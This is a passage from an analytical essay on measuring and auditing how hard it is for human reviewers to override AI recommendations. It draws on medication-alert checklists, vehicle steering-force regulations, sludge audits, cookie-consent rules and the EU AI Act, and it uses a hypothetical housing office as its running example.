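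Baysari, Lowenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability, ease of use and usefulness of I-MeDeSA*, used the I-MeDeSA checklist to assess seven Australian systems, which scored 49% on average. Three reviewers independently gave similar scores (agreement of 0.76, where 1 is perfect). But they had already discussed the ambiguous questions during a trial run, and they doubted that a single reviewer without that preparation could apply the checklist consistently.

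A system could score low without being badly designed. Some hospitals displayed only severe warnings to avoid overwhelming doctors, then lost points because their software did not distinguish severe warnings from minor ones. Some questions also depended on earlier answers, so a system could lose several points for one missing feature. Baysari and colleagues recommend adjusting the total when a question doesn't apply.

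A longer successor, TEMAS, has 66 questions, including 11 on what users can do from within the warning. *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems* (Zheng, Van Dort and colleagues, 2021) reports that when 18 staff at six hospitals tried TEMAS, agreement between colleagues assessing the same system was only 0.26 to 0.46. This was partly because most of the assessors were pharmacists, and some didn't know what doctors saw. One couldn't answer whether doctors were able to change an order. Anyone measuring friction could make the same mistake by testing the software from an administrator's account with more permissions than the reviewer's.

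Both checklists can show that a warning lacks a useful button, but a yes-or-no answer cannot distinguish an override that takes two seconds from one that takes 43. Another participant in the TEMAS trial complained that some features were only partly in place, so neither "yes" nor "no" described them.

In their broader framework, Gaube and colleagues treat the effort of intervening as a combination of cognitive load, time and physical resources. They tried out the framework's template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the template's intervention step, organisations specify the types of intervention and when they happen. An organisation could add the keystroke-level times for accepting and overriding to that entry, so that it could compare the burden across systems as well as describe it.

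The measurements are most useful together. Path times measure the friction, planted errors show how many mistakes get through, and a randomised comparison can test whether the friction affects that number.

| Measurement | Calculation | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Step count** | Steps to override − steps to accept | Extra actions on the screen | How long each action takes |
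| **Keystroke-level difference** | Predicted seconds to override − predicted seconds to accept | Extra time for a practised user | Composing reasons, waiting for approval, fear of blame |
| **Observed handling time** | Median time after clicking "reject" − median time after clicking "accept" | Extra time that real users take, including writing | Overrides that people never start |
| **Abandoned overrides** | Started overrides that end in acceptance ÷ all started overrides | Possible cases of friction changing a decision | People who avoid the form from the outset |
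| **Override rate** | Overrides ÷ recommendations reviewed | How often people reject the AI | Whether they were right, and how hard it was |
| **Weight of advice** | (Final − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | How far people move towards the AI | Whether persuasion or effort moved them |
| **RAIR and RSR** | Correct switches, or correct answers kept, ÷ the relevant disagreements | Whether people follow the AI at the right times | Workplaces that collect no first answer |
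| **Seeded-error catch rate** | Planted errors rejected ÷ planted errors seen | How well review works under one arrangement | Why people missed the rest |
| **Randomised friction** | Change in missed error rate ÷ change in friction | How many errors the added cost lets through | Kinds and amounts of friction outside the experiment |
| **Design checklist** | "Yes" answers ÷ applicable questions | Missing features | The size of the burden |

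## Can override friction be audited as a property of the system?

Regulators already measure how hard it is to override one kind of automation. When a car steers itself, a driver who disagrees has to turn the wheel against the car's motor. For several steering functions, *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) limits the force this takes to 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram object. The regulation comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries use when they approve new models.

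### A limit on steering force

The limit applies to emergency steering, which swerves to avoid a collision, and to automated lane changes, which start when the driver switches on the indicator. It also applies to corrective steering, which briefly turns a drifting car back towards its lane.

To test a lane change, a driver travels along a straight track at 10 km/h above the lowest speed at which the system will change lanes. A second car overtakes, because the system may not change lanes until it has detected a vehicle behind it. The driver then switches on the indicator and, as the car starts to move across, holds the wheel firmly to keep going straight. An instrument records the force on the wheel, which must not exceed 50 newtons. The driver then repeats the test in the other direction. For emergency steering, the manufacturer must document how it keeps the force below the limit.

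A driver who agrees with the car lets the wheel turn and uses no force, so the 50-newton limit on the force needed to override it is also a limit on override friction.

The test works because force is a single physical quantity, and a second laboratory that follows the same procedure should get much the same reading. The pass mark then determines whether the car is acceptable. The procedure still needed refining, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments*, a history of changes to the rules, lists later additions on tolerances, a minimum of 100 instrument readings a second, and the use of a steering robot to measure the force.

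The pass mark came from the car industry. An early draft of the rules only told designers to avoid "excessive intervention" in the steering. OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, asked for objective thresholds instead in its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016). After bench tests at 50 newtons, OICA reported that all participants agreed people could handle the force easily. The figure is therefore based on what people could manage on a test bench and doesn't measure how many bad steering decisions drivers correct.

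### What later vehicle rules added

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) covers emergency lane-keeping, which steers or brakes a car that is about to leave its lane. It keeps the 50-newton limit and adds that steering support must not drop suddenly once the driver overrides. If the system corrects the car by braking individual wheels, the driver must be able to override it by turning the steering wheel no more than 25 degrees.

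Switching the whole system off must take at least two deliberate actions, such as selecting a menu option and confirming it, and the system comes back on when the driver next starts the car. Rejecting one intervention is therefore easier than rejecting all of them. The housing office could do the same, with one click to reject a recommendation and a setting that requires confirmation to hide every recommendation for the day. The European Commission recognised that too many unnecessary interventions might lead drivers to switch the system off, so it requires only a warning, not a correction, when a car crosses a dashed line.

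UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises. Drivers must be able to override the system or switch it off at any time, and the limit on steering force is still 50 newtons. If a driver brakes harder than the system, it may not resume control of the car's speed until the driver takes a separate action. These systems do too many things for one track test to cover, so approval combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of cars in use.

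The rule is different when the car drives and the driver does not have to supervise it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, sets no limit in newtons. The manufacturer chooses a force and duration high enough to prevent accidental overrides, varies them according to whether the driver is paying attention, and justifies the choice to the testers. The car may reduce or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. So how hard an override should be depends partly on whether the person or the system is meant to be in charge.

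### Adding up the burden of paperwork

Governments audit friction that is more like the housing officer's form. Behavioural scientists call unjustified obstacles in public services "sludge", and *Fixing frictions* draws on ten case studies of how governments find and measure it. A sludge audit follows a person's route through a service and records what each step requires.

New South Wales, Australia, has one of the best-known methods for auditing friction, which includes an audit of time and cost. NSW Government's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’* gives the example of a simple application that requires four hours of searching and reading, two calls to a helpline and three forms of identification. According to the OECD's *Fixing frictions*, a tested, step-by-step method makes audits easier to repeat and compare, and teams can do them without behavioural scientists, although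 inexperienced teams benefit from a mentor.

New South Wales credits the idea of a sludge audit to the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His *Sludge and Ordeals* (2019) reports that the US government imposed 9.78 billion hours of paperwork on the public in 2015. Federal agencies estimate how long each form takes and multiply that by the number of times people complete it, so they can add up the hours spent on very different forms.

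A total of this kind would mislead for overrides. If officers override 160 of 1,000 recommendations and each override takes 41 seconds longer than accepting, the extra work totals about 1 hour and 50 minutes. If the form discourages half of those overrides, the total falls to about 55 minutes, and the form appears less burdensome because it has stopped people from correcting the AI. An override audit should therefore report the friction of a single override and count missed errors separately.

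### Making refusal as easy as acceptance

A measure of override friction must compare the effort of accepting an AI's output with the effort of overriding it, and rules on online tracking make a similar comparison. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, and the French data protection authority, CNIL, has applied a similar principle to refusing consent. In January 2022, CNIL announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them.

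Outsiders can measure this kind of friction without a company's cooperation. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues used a program to examine consent pop-ups on the 10,000 most popular websites in Britain. They analysed 680 sites that used one of five common consent tools. Half had no button for rejecting all tracking, and only 12.6% let visitors reject everything in as few clicks as it took to accept.

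Nouwens and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 40 people saw different consent pop-ups as they browsed. Removing the reject button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The extra clicks needed to refuse probably do not explain the whole increase, since some people may not have realised they could refuse. An auditor of AI oversight should therefore record where the reject button is and whether the reviewer can see it, as well as how many clicks it takes to reject.

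Some differences are harder to turn into a rule. In 2023 a taskforce of European data protection authorities reported that most of its members considered it unlawful to offer an accept button without a way to refuse on the same page. But it concluded that it could not impose a general standard for colour and contrast, so a site can offer accept and refuse buttons that each take one click and still make the first bright green and the second pale grey.

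Equal effort is a natural pass mark for cookie banners because the law aims to protect a free choice, and neither accepting nor refusing is a mistake. Overriding an AI can be a mistake, so equal effort isn't always the right target for a review screen.

### An audit of the housing office

An audit of the officer's software could combine the track test's fixed procedure, the sludge audit's attention to everything around the form, and the two-path comparison used for cookies. No published audit appears to have done this for an AI system, although *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls for system-level audits of whether AI agents support the oversight they rely on.

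The auditor first chooses the tasks. These should include rejecting a recommendation to refuse support, rejecting a recommendation to grant it, changing the amount, and reversing a decision the officer accepted the day before. Just as the track test covers lane changes in both directions, this audit should compare overrides in both directions, because an average would hide any difference between them. For example, if rejecting a refusal requires 120 characters of explanation and rejecting a grant takes one click, the software makes it easier to correct the AI when it is too generous than when it is too harsh.

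Each task needs a precise end point. It is better to stop the clock when the office has recorded the decision and the officer has nothing left to do than when she clicks reject, because she may still have to enter the new decision in another system. Accepting can also leave work to do, as in the Home Office's IPIC tool. For an AI agent that is about to delete a folder, the clock should run until the agent has actually stopped, and the auditor should check that it does not start again by itself.

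Next, the auditor records both paths with a script, a small program that operates the software as a user would. The script should log in with an ordinary officer's account, not an administrator's. It opens a test file and accepts the recommendation, then restores the file and rejects the same recommendation, recording every click, key press and loading time. It can also find unwritten requirements, for example by submitting explanations of 1, 50, 119 and 120 characters to see which the form accepts.

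The script works much faster than a person, so the auditor has to use the keystroke-level model to convert its list of actions into the time a person would take. To make the result repeatable, the auditor should also state the typing speed, the screen size, the internet connection and the point at which the clock starts. These details correspond to the tolerances and sampling rates that regulators had to add to the steering test.

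The third step is to read the workplace rules and match them to the tasks. The auditor should also find out who reads the explanations and what they do with them. One line in a manual, such as "team leaders will discuss frequent rejections at the monthly review", may discourage overrides more than the whole form does.

The auditor can then time real officers to get the measurements that a script cannot provide. To separate the time spent handling the form from the time spent deciding what to do, the auditor could give each officer a card with the decision and an explanation to copy. In a second round, officers would write their own explanations. In each round, the friction is the extra time it takes to override rather than accept, and only the second round includes the time spent composing an explanation. With 20 officers whose times typically vary by 20 seconds, the average would have a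 margin of error of about 9 seconds.

To test whether officers override the AI when they should, which these timings don't measure, the auditor plants errors among correct recommendations. An office that cannot edit what the AI displays can reuse closed cases in which an appeal showed that the AI was wrong. It changes the names and dates, blocks any letters to applicants, and puts the cases back in the queue. If an update has since corrected the AI's output on those cases, the auditor will need a mock-up of the old screen.

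Where it is safe, the office can then vary how much effort an override takes, for example by removing the explanation box for a random half of its officers. The vendor may have to make that change. But the office controls its own rules, so it could instead waive the supervisor's approval in randomly chosen weeks and compare how many planted errors officers catch with and without it. The office should not experiment with a step that protects applicants from serious harm until someone has checked what would replace it.

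Finally, the auditor repeats the work when something changes. Suppliers of web-based software can alter a screen overnight, so the office can run the saved script every night and investigate if the number of steps changes. The auditor should review the workplace documents again when there is a new target or approval rule. The planted-error test is worth repeating after a major update to the AI, even if the screen is identical, because the AI's mistakes may be harder to spot. UNECE Regulation 79 requires manufacturers to document which software version the approval covers. An override audit should likewise record the versions of the software, the AI model and the staff rules.

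| Step | What it needs | Who can do it without the vendor's help |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose tasks** | Past decisions and appeals | The office, or an auditor with access to its records |
| **Record both paths** | An ordinary user account and test files | The office or its auditor, by hand if the contract forbids scripts |
| **Read the workplace rules** | Guidance, targets, approval limits and disciplinary policy | The office, or a regulator with the power to demand documents |
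| **Time real users** | About 20 officers for an hour each | The office, an auditor or university researchers |
| **Plant errors** | Cases with known answers and a block on real decisions | The office and its auditor, if they reuse old cases |
| **Vary the cost** | Control over the screen or the rules | The office for its own rules, but often only the vendor for the screen |
| **Repeat after changes** | The saved script and a record of versions | The office |

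An outsider could do very little of this without access to the office. Anyone can count the clicks on a website's consent pop-up, but a member of the public cannot log in as a housing officer. The obstacle is therefore more often getting the employer's permission than the vendor's.

### Does friction belong to the system?

The steering test measures a property of the car, the force needed to turn the wheel, so a strong driver and a frail one get the same reading if both follow the procedure. How hard that force feels also depends on the driver. The strong driver may barely notice 50 newtons, while someone with arthritis may struggle.

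Similarly, only some parts of override friction depend on the user. The number of clicks, the minimum length of an explanation and the need for a signature are the same whichever officer logs in. Two auditors with the same script should agree on these almost exactly, whereas hospital staff who filled in the TEMAS checklist for the same system often disagreed. The time an override takes does depend on the user, since a slow typist can need several times as long as a fast one to fill in the same form.

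The burden of the extra time also depends on workload. An officer with 40 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has just over 11 minutes for each, and the form's extra 41 seconds take up 6% of that. With 120 files, she has less than four minutes for each, and the extra seconds take up 18%.

How much override friction a system has depends on whether "system" includes the workplace's rules. Suppose a vendor sells identical software to two councils, and only one requires a supervisor's signature for an override. The software adds the same friction at both, but the deployed system has more friction at the council that requires the signature. An audit should therefore report friction from the software and from the employer's rules separately, which also shows who could reduce each.

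Researchers could test how much override friction depends on the interface by asking several groups of officers to use the same two screens. If fast typists, slow typists and new recruits all take longer to override on screen A than on screen B, the ranking is a property of the screens, even though the size of the gap varies. The ranking may differ between groups, however. Experienced staff might quickly find the right code in a menu of 60 reasons, while newcomers would be faster typing a sentence. In that case, the audit should give a separate figure for each group, because no single figure describes the difference.

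Fear of blame is the hardest part of override friction to attribute to the system. Two officers can read the same disciplinary policy and react differently, perhaps because one is on a temporary contract. The auditor can record the policy and how often the office has applied it, and survey staff anonymously about what they expect to happen if they reject ten recommendations in a week. The policy is part of the deployed system, but the survey answers describe the people working under it and may change when the staff change.

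Vehicle regulators face a milder version of this problem. In Regulation 171, UNECE separates requirements that a system must always meet, those it can only aim to meet, and those that testers can check more easily by examining the design than by measuring performance. Penalties for overriding fit the last group. An auditor can find out whether the office gives a warning to anyone who overrides a correct recommendation, and doesn't need to measure fear to do so.

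Override friction can be audited as a property of a deployed system if the audit specifies the user and the rules that user works under. Claiming that the measured friction also predicts how many errors a particular officer will miss requires evidence from tests with planted errors.

### An easy button with a penalty behind it

An office that wants to do well in an audit could remove the explanation box and instead have a manager question everyone who rejects a recommendation. The measured time difference would fall to zero, but officers would have more reason than before to click "accept". This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve the score.

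The European lane-keeping rule guards against a physical version of this trick. A car could require little force to override and then suddenly withdraw its steering support, leaving the driver worse off for having intervened. The test therefore checks what happens after the override as well as the force. An audit of the housing office should also check what happens to the officer after the click. It could count time spent answering follow-up questions as part of the time an override takes, and check whether officers who override more often get worse appraisals after allowing for the quality of their decisions.

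The office could also close the gap by adding a 41-second delay before the accept button works. Publishing the time for each path would reveal this. A delay might be worthwhile if officers used it to read the file, but then they should catch more planted errors.

As a further check, the auditor can plant errors and measure how often officers catch them, which is what ultimately matters. If officers catch no more errors after the form is removed, the auditor should ask whether the friction has moved somewhere else or whether the form was never the main problem. Officers might learn to recognise planted cases, but the auditor can make that harder by using real past mistakes and changing them each time.

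### Setting a pass mark

There is no agreed limit on override friction. The 50-newton limit at least concerned one action that almost every driver performs in the same way. A delay of, say, 20 seconds matters less to a housing officer with a week to decide than to a person trying to stop an AI agent. A 20-second limit could also rule out a demanding check that prevents dangerous overrides, and it might encourage vendors whose software takes 5 seconds to let that time rise to 20.

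An audit can be useful without a pass mark. An office can compare how hard it is to override the AI before and after a software update, for the AI's refusals and its grants, or between two vendors' products before buying. If the two vendors' AIs make similar errors and one takes 41 seconds longer to override, the office has grounds to ask why.

Experiments could eventually show how much friction to allow in particular jobs. In the earlier hypothetical experiment, each second of friction raised the rate of missed errors by about 0.2 percentage points. An office willing to accept a rise of 2 points would set its limit at about ten seconds, if each second had the same effect and a drop in wrong overrides did not offset the harm. Without such results, any limit in seconds would be largely a guess.

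UNECE Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, is a better model for now. It sets no fixed force, so manufacturers have to explain their threshold and testers have to assess the explanation. The housing office could explain why rejecting a recommendation takes 41 seconds longer, which mistakes the extra work is meant to prevent, and what evidence it has that the work prevents them. Management's wish for a record would be a weak reason if nobody reads the explanations. This approach relies more on the auditor's judgement, so two auditors may disagree, but very different jobs do not have to meet the same number.

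Some requirements need no numerical limit, such as a reject button that is visible without scrolling or a stop button that works at once.

### When the audit watches the workers

Auditing the interface can turn into monitoring the people who use it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each case while approving just as many, whether they disagree less as they tire, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The paper warns that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance.

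The objection is strongest against permanent logs of each person's decisions. These logs can discourage overrides. They can also make the data unreliable, because an officer who knows her manager can see how long she spent on every file may leave files open to look careful.

Much of the audit needs no data about individual staff. The script runs on a test account, and the workplace rules are documents. For the timing sessions, the auditor can recruit volunteers and keep the recordings from their managers. Planted errors do measure how staff perform, but the auditor can report only the office-wide rate and delete the individual results. The paper suggests using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, which is less threatening than a disciplinary meeting. Using them this way still requires someone to know who missed the error, so an audit of the software alone should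 not do it.

Group figures do little to protect individual reviewers in a small office. If four people review housing files and the report shows that the team missed half of the planted errors, their manager may easily work out who missed them. The auditor could combine results from several offices that use the same software and rules, or ask officers from another council to take the test. Visiting officers would not feel the same pressure from the local manager, so their results would reflect the screen more than the workplace.

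Withholding individual results protects staff, but an auditor may then miss that the form is a minor nuisance for most of the team and a serious barrier for one officer whose disability makes typing painful. Letting staff report such problems confidentially would help, especially if the reports go to someone with no say over their pay.

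## Should oversight evaluations report override friction next to model accuracy?

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to state each system's accuracy in its instructions. No equivalent rule covers how hard the system's output is to override. A council buying housing software could therefore learn that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not that rejecting its recommendation takes a form and a supervisor's signature.

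### What Article 14 requires

The Act comes closest to addressing override friction in Article 14, on human oversight. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to “disregard, override or reverse the output” in any particular situation. It doesn't limit how many clicks, how much time or what permission this may take, so people would still be able to override a system that required an hour of paperwork instead of one click.

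Other parts of the article could support a challenge. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must design it with suitable interface tools so that people can oversee it effectively, and the oversight measures must fit the risks. A regulator could argue that a form so long that nobody finishes it fails these requirements. A form that adds 41 seconds, like the housing office's, would be much harder to judge.

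In one case the Act does require more work to accept the AI's output than to reject it. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, for instance by matching faces on camera footage to a database, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Governments can drop this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law treats it as disproportionate.

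These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In an EU country, the housing software would probably belong to this group, which includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for public assistance. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, also gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain systems used by public authorities. The Act's transitional rules apply this later date to systems already on the market when the duties start, so an office that bought its software early may have until 2030.

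### Standards and official guidance

Companies will probably look to technical standards for the details, because the law presumes that a system meets a requirement if it follows a harmonised European standard covering that requirement. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition published by the German standards body DIN, has separate clauses in its contents list on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and others on reaction time, overload and testing for automation bias. No heading mentions the effort of overriding, although several of these clauses could cover it.

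Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has issued non-binding advice for companies to use until the standards are ready. The agency suggests countering automation bias with a "forced error mode" that tests how far staff trust the system, which is in effect a seeded-error test built into the product, but it refers companies to governance measures for the ability to override. In an example that closely resembles the housing office, it says software that grants aid to families should show staff how accurate its predictions are turning out to be. A company could follow all of this advice without comparing how much work it takes to accept the AI's output with how much it takes to override it.

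Under British data protection law, as amended in 2025, a decision is solely automated when no person is meaningfully involved in making it. In its guidance on AI, the ICO expects reviewers to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. It also warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its output, their decisions may count as automated. An office whose reviewers routinely agree would want to know whether they do so because the AI is right or because overriding it means filling in a long form. The guidance does not include a measure of override effort, which would help the office find out.

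In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to define, assess and document how people oversee an AI, and to include a way to appeal and override its decisions in their plans for monitoring it after launch. NIST leaves them to decide what to measure.

How a regulator checks these duties matters as much as their wording. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect methods to range from simple checklists to experiments in which reviewers face real errors. One of their sample checklist items is whether a stop button exists. The housing office could tick a similar item for its reject button even if using the button took two minutes instead of two seconds.

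### What medical researchers already report

Reporting guidelines for medical AI come closer to what a friction report would need. DECIDE-AI, which Baptiste Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers early tests of AI systems that support clinical decisions. Researchers who follow it describe how the AI's output appeared to users, preferably with an image, and how the final decision came about. They also report how often users agreed with the AI, why they departed from it, how usable the system was, and what changed in it during the study.

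CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for randomised trials, calls for less detail about the user. Researchers following it report which version of the AI they tested, how its output contributed to decisions, and the results of any error analysis.

Neither guideline covers how much longer it takes to reject the AI's advice than to accept it. A hospital could report that doctors followed the AI in 95% of cases and include a clear screenshot without revealing that rejecting the advice meant phoning a pharmacist. Researchers who follow DECIDE-AI already have to study the screen and users' disagreements with the AI, so timing how long it takes to accept and reject advice would add little work.

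### Why accuracy is not enough

A model's accuracy measures its recommendations before anyone reviews them. The number of wrong decisions that reach people also depends on how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct recommendations they reject. In this invented comparison, two systems each make 1,000 recommendations.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's accuracy** | 95% | 90% |
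| **Wrong recommendations** | 50 | 100 |
| **Share of errors caught** | 20% | 70% |
| **Missed errors** | 40 | 30 |
| **Wrong overrides** | 5 | 8 |
| **Wrong decisions in total** | 45 | 38 |

A buyer who saw only the accuracy figures would choose A, although B leads to fewer wrong decisions after review.

This argument supports reporting how well review works, but not necessarily friction, because a buyer could compare systems by the share of errors caught alone. That share doesn't show what to fix, though. Reviewers of system A might miss errors because each override needs a countersignature, a rule the office can change, or because A's mistakes are subtle, in which case a shorter form won't help. Friction figures are also available much earlier, since a developer can count steps before the first customer has reviewed a case.

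Friction figures would also help people judge organisations that answer criticism of their AI by saying that a person reviews every case. The EDPS briefing on human oversight describes how such review failed in the Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare recipients' income reports with tax records and issued debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number issued. In Poland's employment offices, advisers were allowed to change the algorithm's classification of a job seeker, but some local managers discouraged or banned it. An accuracy figure would not have revealed either problem, but a report that had to list targets and permissions might have.

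Both cases fit Gaube and colleagues' warning that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

### The objections

Psychologists usually test a scale extensively before they trust its scores, and nobody appears to have done this for override friction. An evaluation therefore can't justify converting the housing office's 41 seconds into a risk rating, but it can still report the time. Anyone with the software and a stopwatch can check that figure, even without knowing how it affects errors.

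A figure of 41 seconds can still look more exact than it is, because the real time varies so much with typing speed. A report can state the assumed typing speed and give a range. Model accuracy needs similar care. If a developer measures 80% accuracy on 200 test cases, the margin of error is about five and a half percentage points, and the result may not hold for next year's applicants.

The resources needed are a more serious problem, at least for tests with planted errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that such tests need people with expertise in research methods, and that legal uncertainty is hardest on small businesses with no compliance department. Suppose a council plants 100 wrong recommendations among 300 correct ones. At just over 11 minutes a file, one officer would need 75 hours, or ten working days, to review all 400. The council could reduce this to about 19 hours by adding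 only the 100 errors to the normal workload and asking a senior colleague to check any overrides of real recommendations, but that is still a lot for a team of three.

Counting override steps and listing approval rules takes far less time than running a test with planted errors. It could therefore be reasonable to require the count and the list from every organisation, but the test only from large ones or where a mistake could do serious harm. Small councils that use the same software under similar rules could also share a test.

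An interface may change soon after it is measured. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The researchers made six changes to the tutors' interface for the final weeks, so a report from the first month would have been out of date by the end of term. Putting a date and version number on each report would at least let readers check whether it still applied.

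The tutors' experience also suggests that a report should state what happens to users' corrections. A new filter let the tutors choose which conversations to review and made the work more stimulating, but they remained unsure whether their corrections mattered. The lecturer had used their feedback to update the assistant only once. People may put less effort into correcting an AI if they never see a result, even when the button is easy to press.

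Finally, publishing friction could push vendors to make every override easy, including those that should be hard. Some extra steps mostly prevent mistakes, as the written justifications did in the antibiotics trial. Reporting wrong overrides next to the time difference would counter some of this pressure, because wrong overrides would rise if a vendor removed a useful check. This would not help where an organisation reported only steps and seconds because it could not afford a test with planted errors. The best protection then would be a sentence explaining what each extra step is for, though readers would have to decide whether to believe it.

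### A score, a description or a table

A single score would be the easiest to compare, but someone would have to decide how many seconds of typing equal a supervisor's signature. If a score adds one point for every ten seconds of form-filling and four points for a required approval, an office with a 41-second form and no approval scores about 4. An office where rejecting the AI's output takes one click and a supervisor's signature also scores about 4. The first office needs a shorter form and the second needs to let its officers override the AI without approval, but readers couldn't tell that from the scores.

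A plain description with screenshots avoids arbitrary weights and costs almost nothing. It can also show details that are hard to quantify, such as the colours of the two buttons. However, comparing ten vendors would mean reading ten descriptions and counting the steps in each. An office could also describe whatever it already does as the best possible arrangement. Langer, Lazar and Baum see this as a general risk in audits of oversight, because without concrete standards almost any design could pass.

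A short table seems the best compromise, ideally with a screenshot of each path. It keeps the different kinds of friction separate, and anyone can check most of the entries. The example below covers recommendations to refuse support at the housing office. The office, its rules and its test results are invented, and the times for using the form are keystroke-level estimates.

| | Entry | Who supplies it |
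|---|---|---|
| **Versions** | Software 4.2, AI model from March, staff rules from May | Developer and office |
| **AI's accuracy** | 80% | Developer |
| **Steps** | Accept: 1 click. Override: 4 clicks and 120 key presses | Developer |
| **Seconds** | Accept: 3. Override: 44, plus about 30 to compose the explanation | Developer, with composing time from the office |
| **Permission** | Accept: none. Override: supervisor's approval above £800 a month, which takes the officer 2 minutes and the applicant 3 hours | Office |
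| **Order** | The AI's answer appears before the documents | Developer |
| **Default** | Nothing takes effect until the officer clicks | Developer |
| **Time available** | 11 minutes per file | Office |
| **Planted errors caught** | 54 of 100 (plausible range 44–63%) | Office |
| **Wrong overrides** | 9 of 300 correct recommendations (plausible range 2–6%) | Office |
| **Purpose of the extra work** | A manager reads the explanations each month and reports AI errors to the developer | Office |

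The seconds an override takes should be compared with the time available for each file. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. The housing office's form would take as long as checking almost three of those answers, but only a small part of the officer's 11 minutes.

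A reader can also use the table to estimate how many wrong decisions reach applicants. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 200 are wrong, and officers who catch 54% of them miss 92. They also reject about 24 of the 800 correct ones. That makes about 116 wrong decisions, so about 88% of final decisions are right, compared with 80% of the AI's recommendations.

The table cannot show why officers missed 46 of the planted errors or whether a shorter form would help. The office should also fill in a second table for recommendations to grant support.

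### Who should report

Neither the developer nor the council could fill in the whole table alone. The developer knows how many clicks its software requires for an override but not whether the council disciplines staff who reject too many recommendations, and the council may not know how its screen differs from those of other customers.

Article 14 divides the work in a similar way. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, puts others in place. But the provider identifies both kinds before the system goes on sale, when it may know little about the workplaces that will use it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The draft European standard may have the same emphasis. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*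 page, it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

The developer should therefore fill in its rows for the product as delivered and give them to every customer, along with the range of each setting the customer can change. If customers can set the minimum explanation anywhere from 0 to 500 characters, a buyer should know that before signing. The deployer should then correct any rows that its settings have changed, add its own and take responsibility for the complete table. Only the deployer can see all the sources of friction together, and it decides whether applicants' cases go through the system at all.

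The division is different for an AI agent that people install on their own computers. There may be no employer to add rules, and the developer controls both the permission prompt and most of the usage data, so the developer should report everything. Anthropic's test of Claude Code would fill the row for planted errors, but not the rows for steps and wrong overrides.

Until a law or standard requires these reports, buyers can ask for the developer's rows when they invite bids. A large public authority has more power to insist than a small council, but once a vendor has filled in the rows for one customer, it can give them to others with almost no extra work.

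Public bodies may resist publishing their own rows. The Home Office persuaded the ICO that details of its IPIC tool could help people evade immigration controls. That concern hardly applies to the number of clicks or the need for a signature, which reveal nothing about how the software selects cases. It applies more to planted errors, because a list of the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss could help a dishonest applicant. An office could publish the number of planted errors caught and give the list only to its auditor or regulator.
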